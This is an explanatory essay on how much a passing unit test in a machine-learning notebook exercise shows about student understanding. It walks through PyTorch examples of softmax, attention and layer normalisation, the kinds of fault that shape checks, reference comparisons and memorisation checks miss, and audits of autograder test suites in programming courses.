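# What passing automated unit tests shows about student understanding in machine-learning notebooks

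## Notebook exercises, their tests, and what a pass is taken to show

Many machine-learning courses set programming exercises in notebooks, documents that mix explanation with cells of code that the student can edit and run. The student reads a passage, fills in a missing function and runs a unit test, a short program that runs one function on chosen inputs and reports whether the result meets a stated condition. In courses that give marks, an autograder may run the tests on submitted code and return a result or a mark. How good a pass is as evidence that the student has understood the material depends partly on the test and partly on how the student got the code.

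Courses in alignment engineering, the programming side of research into making AI systems do what people intend, use such exercises heavily. One is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London. Its call for applicants to the ninth round (ARENA, 2026) describes days of pair programming on structured exercises, followed by more open-ended work and a one-week project at the end. For comparison, NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 1* (2026), which adapts an assignment from Stanford's course CS336, has students build a small language model from scratch and run tests that the staff supply. The students work in a repository of ordinary code files rather than a notebook, but the cycle of reading, writing and testing is much the same.

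### One exercise from start to finish

Softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. NYU sets it as a one-point problem, and it takes about three lines to write. The explanation comes first. For a list of scores v, the i-th output is

softmax(v)ᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

so the scores 1, 2 and 3 become about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. There is a trap. The exponential of a large score overflows to infinity in the computer's arithmetic, and infinity divided by infinity gives NaN, the marker for "not a number". But adding the same constant to every score leaves the output unchanged, so a programmer can subtract the largest score from all of them before taking exponentials. The assignment explains this trick and tells students to use it.

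Next comes the function stub, the empty shell that the student fills in. Instructors who work in Jupyter, a common notebook program, can make one with a tool named nbgrader. They write a full solution and mark where it begins and ends. As nbgrader's *Customizing how the student version of an assignment looks* explains, the software then replaces the marked lines with a comment and a line that raises an error. In that format the softmax exercise would look like this:

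```python
def softmax(x, dim):
    """Apply softmax to x along dimension dim."""
    # YOUR CODE HERE
    raise NotImplementedError
```

A student might replace the last two lines with these:

```python
    shifted = x - x.max(dim=dim, keepdim=True).values
    exps = torch.exp(shifted)
    return exps / exps.sum(dim=dim, keepdim=True)
```

Below the answer sits a test cell. nbgrader's *Creating and grading assignments* recommends assert statements, which raise an error when a condition is false; a cell that runs to its end without an error passes. A test cell for softmax could read:

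```python
x = torch.randn(4, 5)
out = softmax(x, dim=1)
assert out.shape == x.shape
assert torch.allclose(out, torch.softmax(x, dim=1), rtol=0, atol=1e-6)
```

The first assert is a shape check, which tests only the dimensions of an output array, not its values. Here it confirms that a table of four rows and five columns produces a table of the same size, so a function that returned its input unchanged would also pass. The second assert is a reference-output comparison, which compares the student's output with that of a known correct solution on the same input. The reference here is the softmax function in PyTorch, the programming library the student is using. The number at the end sets the tolerance, which is how far the output can differ from the reference and still pass. NYU uses a test of this second kind for softmax, called `test_softmax_matches_pytorch`.

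A hidden test is one that the student cannot read before submitting. nbgrader's example is a function that lists square numbers. The student's copy includes a check that `squares(1)` gives `[1]`, but the instructor keeps the check that `squares(2)` gives `[1, 4]`, and the software restores it when grading. A function that always returned `[1]` would pass the visible check but fail the hidden one. Any kind of test can be hidden, including a shape check or a reference-output comparison.

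nbgrader can evaluate an expression in the solution copy and turn the result into an assert statement, so the instructor need not write the reference values by hand. The statement can show the expected answer or contain a scrambled version, which lets students run the test without seeing the answer.

When a notebook passes every test, nbgrader's validation command prints "Success! Your notebook passes all the tests." Instructors following the nbgrader guide see this message too, because they run the tests on their own solution before release. They also run the tests on the student's copy, where every test should fail, and the command prints a different success message when all of them do. Both checks are sensible, but they show only that the tests accept one correct program and reject an empty one. They don't show how the tests handle the programs students mostly write, which fall somewhere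 between the two.

The last part of the exercise is the solution, which ARENA participants can read at any time. In *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, a participant who had finished the in-person programme reports that each exercise isolates a small concept and comes with a solution. For anything important, such as implementing attention (the part of a language model that lets it draw on earlier words), the participant advises waiting until properly stuck before looking at the solution, and then taking only the missing piece. For routine matters, such as sending results to a logging service, they think it fine to read the solution and remember it.

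### Feedback and certificates

A test result can serve as feedback for the student who ran the test, or as a certificate for someone else who has to judge that student. ARENA's notebooks use tests mainly as feedback. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, written by a former participant and teaching assistant, describes the exercises as small and self-contained, with "a black-and-white correct answer with pre-provided unit tests". Participants seem to notice when this feedback is missing. In its report on the eighth round, ARENA (2026) says some found that the week on evaluating language models gave them too little immediate feedback on whether their work was on track.

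In the classroom, a test is one of several sources of feedback. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* points out that when a pair gets stuck, one partner often knows how to go on, and if neither does, they can call a teaching assistant. Someone who studies the same notebooks alone has no partner or assistant, so they have to rely more on the pass message for feedback.

NYU also uses its tests as certificates. Students run them while they work, then upload their code to a marking service whose autograder checks that the tests pass. Marking requires precautions that feedback hardly needs. The assignment forbids students to edit the test files. nbgrader locks its test cells and reverses any changes to them at marking time, because students would otherwise have an incentive to delete the tests to get full credit. It also marks coarsely, giving either all of a test cell's points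 or none.

ARENA screens applicants before the course begins, using a form, a coding assessment and an interview. It received 571 applications for its eighth round. It judges its own teaching largely by surveys. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* would make knowledge of the notebooks a condition of entry to a programme of short research projects, and would check that knowledge with automated quizzes. One version has 30 questions on four notebooks and a pass mark of 80%. The proposal concedes that applicants might game such a system, but answers that other programmes could judge them by the research they went on to produce.

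Gaming a test means fitting code to it to get a pass instead of solving the problem. Students who want only feedback have little reason to do this, since they would fool only themselves, but a certificate gives them a reason. Students also know whether they passed by thinking for an hour or by copying the solution two clicks away, and can discount the result accordingly. An admissions officer or a lecturer who sees the same result doesn't know how the student got it. So the same test may work well as feedback but poorly as a certificate.

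### What there is to observe

Teachers can't see understanding directly, only whether a student completes certain tasks. For code, at least five kinds of task are worth distinguishing. NYU's assignment includes versions of all five, mostly in the parts that no unit test covers.

- Explaining the code. For softmax, this means saying why one subtracts the largest score. NYU asks why a 16-bit integer is a suitable format for storing the pieces of text, called tokens, that its model reads. (The vocabulary has 10,000 entries, and the format has room for 65,536.)
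- Predicting its output. If every score rises by 5, what does softmax return? The same probabilities as before. NYU asks for a related kind of prediction, about cost: students work out how much more computation a model needs when its maximum input grows from 1,024 tokens to 16,384.
- Changing it for a new case. NYU's students move a normalisation step from one place in the model to another, retrain it, and compare the results. In other problems they take components out altogether.
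- Finding a fault in it. NYU prints a faulty function and asks what is wrong.
- Choosing what to run next. Students have to find a good learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model, and explain their search strategy. They also have to push the rate up until at least one run breaks down, and relate that point to the best rate.

The faulty function is supposed to turn bytes into text, and NYU shows it returning the right answer for "hello". It decodes the input one byte at a time, which works for plain English letters because each takes one byte in UTF-8, but fails on characters that take several. The assignment's sample text, a greeting in English and Japanese, has 13 characters and 23 bytes. The function would pass a unit test that tried only "hello". NYU instead asks students for an input on which the function fails and a one-sentence explanation. A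 student who can supply both knows something about the code that a pass on "hello" could not show.

None of the five is perfect evidence of understanding either. A student can memorise an explanation, or have one ability without another. Somebody may know exactly why softmax needs the subtraction and still overlook a sum along the wrong dimension in a colleague's code. The last ability is probably the furthest from anything a unit test examines, because somebody else has already decided what to build and what counts as success. Much of the complaint in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* is that supplied tests take away the uncertainty and the decisions that make up real research.

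NYU judges students on a written report, submitted with their code, as well as on whether the code passes the tests. The report includes the explanations and experiments described above. Saying that a student "understands softmax" is therefore vague unless one specifies which of these tasks the student could do.

### From a pass to a student who understands

Inferring any of these abilities from a pass takes two steps. The first is to infer that the code is correct. This inference is wrong when the tests accept an incorrect program (a false pass). For example, if a student leaves out the subtraction in softmax, the function still agrees with the reference on small scores but returns NaN on very large ones, so a test that compared only small scores would accept it.

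The other inference, from correct code to a student who understands, can fail even if the tests are flawless. The code may be mostly a partner's. In *deco's quick takes*, a software developer who posts as deco recalls often being the weaker partner in pair programming at ARBOx, a two-week compressed version of ARENA, and later slowing down to understand the material rather than just complete exercises. (The AI model Claude edited the text from deco's own post.) The code may also come from the solution. In the discussion under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, its author says that even the shorter notebooks often fit into a day only if participants skip exercises or peek at solutions, and that ARENA itself recommends this. Or the code may come from a language model. NYU lets students ask one about concepts and low-level programming but prohibits using it to solve the problems directly. It also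 urges students to switch off AI autocomplete, because staff have found that autocomplete makes it much harder to engage deeply with the content.

A careful student can also pass the softmax problem without cheating and still be unable to explain why its trick works, because the problem gives both the formula and the trick in words that translate almost line by line into code.

Students can also fail tests on material they understand. A student who understands softmax may mistype a variable name, or may write a correct program that the tests reject (a false fail).

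Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how these possibilities add up. Write U for "the student understands". Then

P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) · P(U) / [P(pass | U) · P(U) + P(pass | not U) · P(not U)]

In a hypothetical class of 1,000 students, 600 understand the exercise and 95% of them pass, which makes 570 passes. If 50% of the other 400 also pass, they add 200 more. The probability that a student who passed understands the exercise is then 570 out of 770, or about 74%, up from 60% for the whole class. If 90% of the others pass instead, perhaps because the solution is one click away, they add 360 passes and the probability is 570 out of 930, or about 61%, so a pass gives an outside reader almost no evidence of understanding.

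Students who understand pass at the same rate in both versions of the class. A pass is weak evidence of understanding when many students who don't understand also pass, and a teacher who looks only at how many good students pass won't notice this. In both versions, a fail is more informative than a pass. In the first, 30 students who understand fail along with 200 who do not, so a fail lowers the probability of understanding from 60% to about 13%. In the second, a fail lowers it to about 43%.

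The same figures give a rough idea of how much improving the tests could help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 200 passes from students who do not understand consist of 160 correct programs and 40 false passes, and that every pass from a student who understands rests on correct code. A perfect test would remove only the 40 false passes, raising the probability of understanding after a pass from 74% to 78%. In the second class, if 340 of the 360 passes from students who do not understand come from correct programs, a perfect test would raise the probability from 61% to about 63%. Most of the doubt in these examples lies in the second inference, from correct code to understanding, which better tests cannot strengthen. With other numbers, the first inference could be the weaker one, and finding out which is weaker in a real course requires evidence.

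A notebook usually contains many exercises, but repeated passes may add less evidence than their number suggests, because a student who leans on a partner or copies solutions is likely to do so more than once. If each pass were independent evidence, five in a row would raise the probability for the first class from 60% to about 97%. If instead everyone who passes the first exercise passes the other four in the same way, the probability stays at the 74% that one pass gave. Real classes presumably fall somewhere between, depending on how consistent such habits are.

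## What shape checks and reference comparisons can detect

A test detects a fault only if the fault changes something the test compares, on the inputs the test uses. This rule lets one work out on paper which wrong programs a test will accept. There are often a lot of them, because many mistakes in machine-learning code leave most of its behaviour intact. Finding out how often students write those programs requires evidence from real submissions.

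Most of the examples here concern attention, which lets each token in a text draw on the others. Every token has a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. The model compares one token's query with another token's key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses the weights to average the values. In Stanford's *Self-Attention and Transformers* (2026), an assignment for the course CS224N, the formula is

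softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. A language model also needs a causal mask, which stops tokens from drawing on later ones by setting those scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Without it, as NYU explains, the later tokens would give away the word that the model is supposed to predict. The whole function is short:

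```python
def attention(Q, K, V):
    scores = Q @ K.transpose(-2, -1) / Q.shape[-1] ** 0.5
    later = torch.ones_like(scores).triu(diagonal=1).bool()
    scores = scores.masked_fill(later, float("-inf"))
    return torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1) @ V
```

### Wrong values in the right shape

Suppose the scaled attention scores for a two-token text, before masking, are [[0, ln 3], [0, 0]], with rows for queries and columns for keys. Softmax over the keys makes each row add up to 1, which gives [[1/4, 3/4], [1/2, 1/2]]. A student who writes `dim=-2` instead of `dim=-1` applies softmax over the queries, which makes each column add up to 1 and gives [[1/2, 3/4], [1/2, 1/4]], an array of the same shape.

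If the two tokens have the values 10 and 20, the correct function and three faulty ones behave like this:

| Code | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | [[1, 0], [1/2, 1/2]] | 10, 15 |
| No mask | [[1/4, 3/4], [1/2, 1/2]] | 17.5, 15 |
| No mask, no scaling | [[1/10, 9/10], [1/2, 1/2]] | 19, 15 |
| No mask, softmax over queries | [[1/2, 3/4], [1/2, 1/4]] | 20, 10 |

All four outputs have the same shape because the two matrix multiplications determine it. Dividing by a constant, filling in minus infinity and taking a softmax along either axis don't change an array's shape. So no shape check on the output can detect any of these faults, whatever inputs it uses.

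The same goes for a student who applies the mask after the softmax instead of before it. The weights become [[1/4, 0], [1/2, 1/2]], so the first token's weights no longer add up to 1 and its output drops to 2.5. A similar error can occur when joining the results of several attention heads, which models run side by side. If one head outputs a₁ and a₂ for the two tokens and another outputs b₁ and b₂, token 1 should end up with a₁ and b₁. If the student reshapes the array without first swapping its axes, token 1 gets a₁ and a₂ instead, but the array is still the right size.

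Professional programmers make these mistakes too. In *Why Attention Fails*, Jahan, Sharma and colleagues (2025) classified 555 faults that developers had reported in attention-based networks. Of the 292 faults specific to attention, 25% concerned masking, the largest category, and another 13% concerned the computation of scores, with causes including missing scaling and misapplied softmax. About 64% of the 292 caused a crash or another explicit error. About 22% were silent, detectable only by inspecting the output, and 14% appeared only after long use or in rare conditions. The true share of silent faults is probably higher, since developers can report only the faults they notice. These proportions may not hold for notebooks, where the code is much shorter, but students could easily make the same mistakes.

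Shape checks catch some mistakes, such as forgetting to transpose the keys. The multiplication `Q @ K` then crashes whenever the number of tokens differs from the length of a query. But if the test uses four tokens and queries of length 4, the code runs and returns an array of the expected shape. A test author can avoid this by giving every dimension a different size. Shape checks also help while a student is still writing the function, and Stanford advises students to assert the shapes of their arrays as they go.

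Sometimes the shape of the output contains almost no information. A loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is a single number however badly the student computed it. The usual culprit is broadcasting, PyTorch's rule for combining arrays of different shapes by stretching them to fit:

```python
pred = torch.tensor([[1.0], [2.0]])     # a column
target = torch.tensor([1.0, 2.0])       # a flat array
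loss = ((pred - target) ** 2).mean()    # 0.5, should be 0
```

The predictions are perfect, but the subtraction pairs every prediction with every target and produces [[0, −1], [1, 0]], whose mean square is 0.5. A model that predicted 1.5 both times would get a lower loss, 0.25, so training would push the model towards predicting the average for every input.

PyTorch's built-in squared loss prints a warning in this situation. In *User warning incorrect target size. Sizes appear to be correct*, a forum user quotes the warning for a column of 32 predictions and a flat array of 32 targets, and reports printing both sizes and finding them the same. But a warning doesn't stop the program, so a test can still pass, and the handwritten version above prints no warning.

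### How close is close enough

A reference comparison checks values, so it can in principle catch every fault described so far. Whether it does so depends partly on the tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round their results, and two correct programs that add up the same numbers in a different order may get slightly different totals. PyTorch accepts a value if

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

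where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. The defaults depend on the function. The first row below comes from PyTorch's *torch.allclose* and the others from PyTorch's *torch.testing*, which documents `assert_close`, a function that also raises an error if the shapes differ.

| Function | Number format | rtol | atol |
|---|---|---|---|
| `allclose` | any | 0.00001 | 0.00000001 |
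| `assert_close` | 64-bit | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| `assert_close` | 32-bit | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 |
| `assert_close` | bfloat16 (a 16-bit format) | 0.016 | 0.00001 |

For an expected value of 1 in the 32-bit format, `allclose` and `assert_close` both allow an error of roughly 0.00001. Their tolerances differ greatly for small values. A language model with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gives each token a probability of 0.0001 on average. At that probability, `allclose` allows an error of about 0.01% of the expected value, while `assert_close` allows 10%.

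Course authors often set their own tolerances. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch*, a public notebook that rebuilds OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, compares each piece with a reference version at an rtol of 0.001 and an atol of 0.0001. These tolerances are reasonable for the quantities it compares, most of which are not tiny. The same atol would be too loose for probabilities. If probability were spread evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, each token would get about 0.00002, and an output of all zeros would pass.

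An rtol of 0.001 can also hide a real fault, such as computing the variance incorrectly in layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales each token's list of numbers to have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. PyTorch's layer computes the variance by dividing by N, the number of entries, but according to the documentation, its general-purpose variance function, `torch.var`, divides by N − 1 by default. A student who calls `torch.var` with its default settings therefore gets a variance that is too large by a factor of N/(N − 1), and normalised values that are too small by a factor of √((N − 1)/N).

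GPT-2's smallest version has lists of 768 entries, and √(767/768) is about 0.99935, so the values come out 0.065% too small. A value that should be 2 becomes 1.9987. With an rtol of 0.001, the test allows an error of 0.002, so the layer passes. It fails with the default tolerances for 32-bit numbers, because the error of 0.0013 is about 65 times what `allclose` permits and about 100 times what `assert_close` permits.

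Testing a small layer is an easy way to find the same mistake without tightening the tolerance. With a list of 4 entries, the mistake makes the values 13% too small, which is outside any sensible tolerance. At an rtol of 0.001, the test misses it only in layers wider than about 500.

I would call the 0.065% fault harmless for building a model. If the student trains the model from scratch, the learned scale can make up the difference, and the model will probably work just as well.

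 But an instructor who wants to know whether the student can tell the two variances apart learns nothing from the pass.

### Inputs and weights that hide a fault

Even with a tolerance of zero, a test can miss a mistake if it uses the wrong inputs. In the two-token example, a student who applies the mask but forgets the scaling still gets the correct output, 10 and 15. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever the score, and token 2's two scores are equal, so they stay equal without the division. A third token, or unequal scores for token 2, would expose the mistake.

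Random inputs avoid most coincidences of this kind, but they may not reveal errors that appear only with large values. The softmax test in the previous section draws its scores from `torch.randn`, which hardly ever produces a number above 5. In the 32-bit format, the exponential overflows only for scores above about 88, so the test author has to add a large score to catch a missing subtraction.

What a test can detect also depends on which outputs it compares. The last token in a text can attend to every token, so a single attention layer gives it the same output with or without a causal mask (15 in the example). A test that compared only that output would accept code with no mask. In a model with several layers, the error would reach the last token indirectly, through the earlier tokens. *Building GPT-2 From Scratch* proposes checking whether the finished model predicts the same next token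 as the reference, which for "I live in France, and I speak" is "French". This is a good check that the pieces fit together, but it misses any error too small to change the predicted token.

Initial weights can also hide faults from a reference comparison. In a new layer normalisation, PyTorch sets every entry of the learned scale to 1 and of the bias to 0. Multiplying by 1 and adding 0 changes nothing, so a student who leaves out both steps still gets exactly the right output. A comparison using trained weights would reveal the omission. If the normalised value is 0.5, the scale 1.5 and the bias 0.2, the layer should return 0.95, but the student's version returns 0.5.

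*Building GPT-2 From Scratch* runs both a shape check and a reference comparison on its layer normalisation. The shape check creates a new layer, feeds it random numbers and prints the shapes. The reference comparison copies GPT-2's trained weights into the new layer, compares the outputs and prints the percentage of values that match. Only the reference comparison could reveal a missing scale. NYU's exercise on linear layers likewise has students load weights that the test provides.

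Loading weights carries a small risk of failing a correct layer. The GPT-2 notebook loads them with a setting that skips any weight whose name has no match in the new layer. If a student wrote a correct layer but called the scale `gamma` instead of `w`, the scale would keep its initial values of one, and the comparison would show a mismatch.

Errors are also hard to detect in untrained attention, because it spreads its weights almost evenly. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a tool that runs 18 quick checks on PyTorch models, and tests it on models with deliberately inserted bugs. One bug mixed up the queries of different texts in the last attention layer of DistilBERT, a small language model. Before training, this changed the outputs for the other texts by only 0.0000025, which was below the tool's threshold at the time.

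That check needs no reference solution. The tool replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. Gwardys used it to find a bug in GCViT, an image model in the widely used library timm. The code should have repeated each image's queries in the order q₀, q₀, q₁, q₁, but it produced q₀, q₁, q₀, q₁, an array of the same shape. As a result, the model's prediction for one image depended on which other images were in the batch.

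An instructor could test a causal mask the same way, by changing the last token and checking that the earlier outputs stay the same. In the two-token example, raising the second value from 20 to 30 leaves the first output at 10 if the mask works, but changes it from 17.5 to 25 if there is no mask. The test should change the token's key as well as its value, because a mask applied after the softmax removes the later value's contribution but still lets the later key affect the first token's weight.

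### Checks on training behaviour

Some checks train the model briefly and watch the loss, whereas the tests so far run the code forwards and examine the output. The most common version tests whether the model can memorise a tiny dataset. NYU recommends this as a first step in debugging, because a correct model should quickly reach nearly zero loss on a single small batch. The University of Washington's *Homework #1*, for a course on advanced machine learning, requires it. Students train a single-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the string "I love machine learning". The loss should go to 0, and the model should then reproduce the string exactly. In a second check, students leave the first three tokens out of the loss and have the model predict the rest.

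Memorisation involves the loss, the data and the weight updates, as well as the function that the student has just written, so it can reveal faults in how correct pieces fit together. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, expects raw scores and applies softmax to them itself. Suppose a student applies softmax first, so that the model's scores pass through it twice. Unit tests on the softmax function and on the cross-entropy function both pass, because both functions are correct. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, the loss of an untrained model starts at about ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21, just as it should. But after the first softmax every score lies between 0 and 1, so even a model that is certain of the right answer can't get the loss below

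ln(1 + 9,999/e) ≈ 8.21

A student who trains a model to memorise a batch will see the loss stall far above zero. With the broadcasting fault, the loss also cannot fall below the variance of the targets, which is 0.25 for targets 1 and 2.

Watching the loss go down is a much weaker check. Stanford correctly tells students that if everything is correct, they "should see a decreasing loss curve", but the curve also decreases with the double softmax, from 9.21 towards 8.21. A falling curve is therefore only mild evidence that there is no fault, though a flat one is good evidence that there is.

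Reaching zero loss doesn't show that the implementation is correct either. A missing causal mask makes memorisation easier, because the model can copy the next token instead of learning to predict it. Washington's requirement that the model reproduce the string helps catch this, because a model that has learned only to copy later tokens has none to copy when it generates text. But with a single string, each token's position determines what it is, so a model could learn the string by position and pass both parts of the check without a mask. Missing scaling is also likely to go undetected, because the model can compensate by learning smaller queries.

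A PyTorch model with a stray call to `.detach()` in the middle still passes shape checks and reference comparisons, because the call doesn't change the outputs. But it breaks the record of operations that PyTorch uses to work out how to adjust each weight, so the layers before the call stop learning from the loss. Testing whether the model can memorise the data catches this only if the layers after the call can't memorise the data by themselves. Checking that every weight receives a gradient is more reliable, and is one of the 18 checks in Gwardys's tool.

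Gwardys also measured how many bugs the memorisation check misses, by inserting 17 kinds of silent bug into 103 working models and then, with the tool unchanged, into 191 models from new families. Training on one batch caught 24% of the bugs in the first group and 22% in the second. Running one training step and confirming that the loss was finite caught 3% and 0%. The full set of checks caught 78% in both groups. Training on one batch almost never caught bugs such as ignored attention masks and mixed-up examples, because they don't stop the loss from falling. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) also calls silent faults the hardest case for tools that monitor the loss, since the loss curve looks the same with or without them.

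The 22% figure probably understates how many bugs the check that NYU and Washington describe would catch, because Gwardys counted a model as passing if its loss fell by 10% within 100 steps, which is far more lenient than requiring a loss near zero. For instance, a model with a double softmax and a vocabulary of 10,000 would pass the lenient version if its loss got most of the way to its floor. The 78% figure may overstate how well the checks work, because Gwardys designed both the checks and the bugs. Of 28 PyTorch bugs that other researchers had collected from Stack Overflow, only 3 were of a kind that the tool might detect. A program inserted Gwardys's bugs into professional models, so none of these percentages measures the share of students' mistakes that the checks would catch.

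A failed memorisation check also gives little idea of where the fault is. Unit tests on single functions narrow the search, but they leave the student less debugging to do.

### Faults and the tests that catch them

The entries for memorisation assume that the loss must come close to zero. Those marked "unlikely" are based on reasoning about which faults a model can learn to compensate for, not on experiments with each one.

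| Fault | Shape check | Reference comparison | Memorising a tiny dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys not transposed | Yes, if text length and query length differ | Yes | Yes, if the lengths differ |
| Causal mask missing | No | Yes, if it includes earlier tokens | Unlikely, though generating text may reveal it |
| Mask applied after softmax | No | Yes, if it includes earlier tokens | Unlikely |
| Scaling missing | No | Yes, if the unmasked scores are unequal | Unlikely |
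| Softmax over queries | No | Yes, with two or more tokens | Unlikely |
| Attention heads joined in the wrong order | No | Yes | Unlikely |
| Column of predictions, flat targets | No | Only if the test supplies a column | Yes, if the targets vary |
| Variance divided by N − 1, width 768 | No | Yes at PyTorch's 32-bit defaults, no at rtol = 0.001 | No |
| Learned scale and bias left out | No | Only with weights other than ones and zeros | Unlikely |
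| Largest score not subtracted in softmax | No | Only with scores above about 88 | Only if scores grow that large |
| Gradient cut in mid-model | No | No | Only if the later layers can't memorise the data alone |
| Softmax applied before cross-entropy | No | Not if each test covers one function | Yes |

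## Audits of test suites: wrong programs that pass and right ones that fail

Counting a test suite's mistakes requires another way to tell which programs are right. Some researchers have run student programs on far more inputs than the course used, or compared two sets of tests and checked by hand where the results differed. Others have planted faults so they knew in advance which programs were wrong. Nearly all of this work comes from general programming courses, and some of it applies better than the rest to machine-learning notebooks.

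### Random inputs in CS 61A

CS 61A, the introductory computer science course at the University of California, Berkeley, had about 1,400 students in autumn 2015. Its first project is a simulator for a dice game called Hog. Two players take turns rolling up to ten dice, and the first to end a turn with at least 100 points wins. For the hardest question, students write the main loop, which has to alternate the players, update both scores, apply some special rules and stop at the right moment.

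In *Fuzz Testing Projects in Massive Courses*, Sridhara, Hou and colleagues (2016) gave students nine hand-written tests for this question, each aimed at a particular difficulty. Students who passed all nine then faced a random-input test, or fuzz test, which played 100 random games and compared the results with the staff solution's. This is a reference-output comparison in which a computer picks the inputs.

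Of the 1,355 students who attempted the question, 656 (48.4%) at some point had a program that passed the nine hand-written tests but contained a logical error that random games exposed. Most of these students fixed the error after failing the random test. If the nine tests had been the only ones, about half the class would have received a pass for a wrong program.

The researchers later ran 173,468 saved versions of the students' code through 1,000 random games and found that 22,375 versions were wrong. A single game exposed 71.6% of these, and the first 100 games exposed 92.7%. So even with the random test, some students got full credit for wrong programs. About 6% of the errors were found only after more than 500 games, and most of these seem to be one mistake that many students made. Game 546 happened to require the tens digit of a three-digit number, which 1,171 of the wrong versions,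 about 5%, got wrong.

### How a rare fault escapes

Suppose a fault shows up on a share p of the possible inputs. One random input misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent random inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each random input has a probability p = 0.006 of exposing a fault, 100 inputs will miss it about 55% of the time and 500 inputs about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a test needs about 3/p random inputs for a 95% chance of catching a fault.

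CS 61A tested every student on the same 100 games so that everyone would be treated alike. The formula therefore applies to a single random draw shared by the whole class. If none of the 100 games triggers a certain fault, every student with that fault passes, as happened with the tens digit.

In Hog, p can take almost any value because many of the rules apply only in certain game states. Attention, by contrast, does the same arithmetic on every input. Leaving out the scaling gives wrong values on practically any random input, so p is close to 1 and one reference comparison is enough. But if a student leaves out the subtraction in softmax, p is practically 0 for scores drawn from `torch.randn`, and thousands more draws would not help. For functions like these, a test author gains more by adding a different kind of input than by adding more of the same kind. Code that splits text into tokens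 is closer to Hog, since it has to handle many unusual cases.

### How many passing programs are wrong

The CS 61A figure counts students who had at least one wrong program that passed. The share of passing programs that are wrong would be more useful for judging whether a passing program is correct.

In *Automating Autograding*, Alkafaween, Albluwi and Denny (2024) ran about 27,000 student attempts at 26 small C exercises from an introductory course at the University of Auckland through two test suites, one written by the instructors and one by GPT-4. When the suites gave different results, the researchers inspected the program themselves. They estimated that the instructors' tests passed 14.6% of the wrong programs, and that 6.9% of the programs they passed were wrong. The second figure is close to the 5% in the hypothetical class described earlier, where 40 of 770 passes came from wrong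 programs.

The rate of false passes varied widely between exercises. Of the 1,260 false passes, 789 came from a single exercise, which asked for a function that reverses the digits of a number. The programs failed on inputs such as 0 and 1,000, which the instructors had not tried. The comparison found no false passes on 11 of the 26 exercises. The true overall rate may be higher, because the researchers counted a program as right whenever it passed both suites.

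Wrenn, Krishnamurthi and Fisler (2018), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, studied larger assignments in an accelerated introductory course. Students submitted their own tests with their programs, so the researchers could add these to the instructors' tests. Before doing so, the researchers wrote several correct solutions that behaved differently wherever the assignment allowed it, and kept only the student suites that accepted all of them. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

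| Assignment | Programs rejected by instructors' tests | Programs rejected with student tests added | Wrong programs among those the instructors passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocDiff (similarity of two documents) | 34% | 46% | 18% |
| Nile (simple recommendation system) | 35% | 35% | Unknown |
| Filesystem (commands for browsing files) | 22% | 26% | 5% |
| MapReduce (a method for processing data in parallel) | 28% | 57% | 40% |

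The entry for Nile is unknown because no student suite accepted all the correct solutions, so the researchers had nothing to add to the instructors' tests. The MapReduce figure comes from only 38 pairs of students. Still, students had submitted these programs for the course, and the instructors had refined the tests over several years and believed they were thorough.

DocDiff is probably the closest of these to a machine-learning exercise, since it turns documents into word counts and computes a number from them. But notebook functions are usually much shorter than any of the four assignments, so a student has fewer places to go wrong in, for example, three lines of softmax. I expect false passes in notebooks to be concentrated in a few exercises, as they were in Auckland, and to come from gaps in the test inputs, such as having no large score or having weights that are all ones.

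### Marks that depend on the choice of tests

Many autograders award the percentage of tests that a program passes, so the same program's mark depends on which tests are in the suite. Clegg, McMinn and Fraser (2020), in *The Influence of Test Suite Properties on Automated Grading of Programming Exercises*, illustrate this with a function that should return the absolute value of a number but returns negative numbers unchanged. The function scores 100% if the only test input is 42, 0% if it is −42, and 50% if both are used. Adding a test on 0 to those two raises the mark to 67%, whereas adding a test on −10 instead lowers it to 33%.

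To see how much this matters on real code, the researchers planted single faults in nine Java classes. They marked each faulty version with thousands of test suites drawn at random from a pool of student-written tests. The average mark was 96.5%, and the marks for a given faulty program had a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points. Marks varied more when the suites were small. For a class that simulates a lift, the standard deviation was about 9.5 points with 10 tests and 2.6 with 100.

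In *Diagnosability, Adequacy & Size* (2022), Clegg, McMinn and Fraser repeated the exercise with students' solutions to five Java classes and found that marks varied more, with a standard deviation averaging 10.1 points. They suggest this is because students' programs often contain several faults and these classes had fewer tests. The follow-up also corrects the earlier paper, which had reported the variation as 84% of the marks lost. That ratio is unreliable because it can change greatly when the typical mark moves from 99% to 100%.

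Notebooks that mark each exercise as all or nothing avoid some of this problem, because the mark doesn't depend on how many tests a fault breaks. But a faulty program still passes if no test in the suite exposes the fault.

Clegg and colleagues advise instructors to make sure their tests run every line of the model solution (full coverage), but they found that this was not enough. One planted fault made the lift start with one rider instead of none, and some suites with full coverage still gave the faulty program 100%. Full coverage means even less in machine-learning notebooks. The attention function has no branches, so any call runs every line, and a suite with only a shape check reaches 100% coverage.

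### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing is a better way for an instructor to find gaps. A program makes faulty copies of the model solution, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted line or a `<` turned into `<=`. The instructor runs the tests on each mutant, and the share that fail is the suite's mutation score. Any mutant that passes is a wrong program, and the instructor can read it and add a test to catch it.

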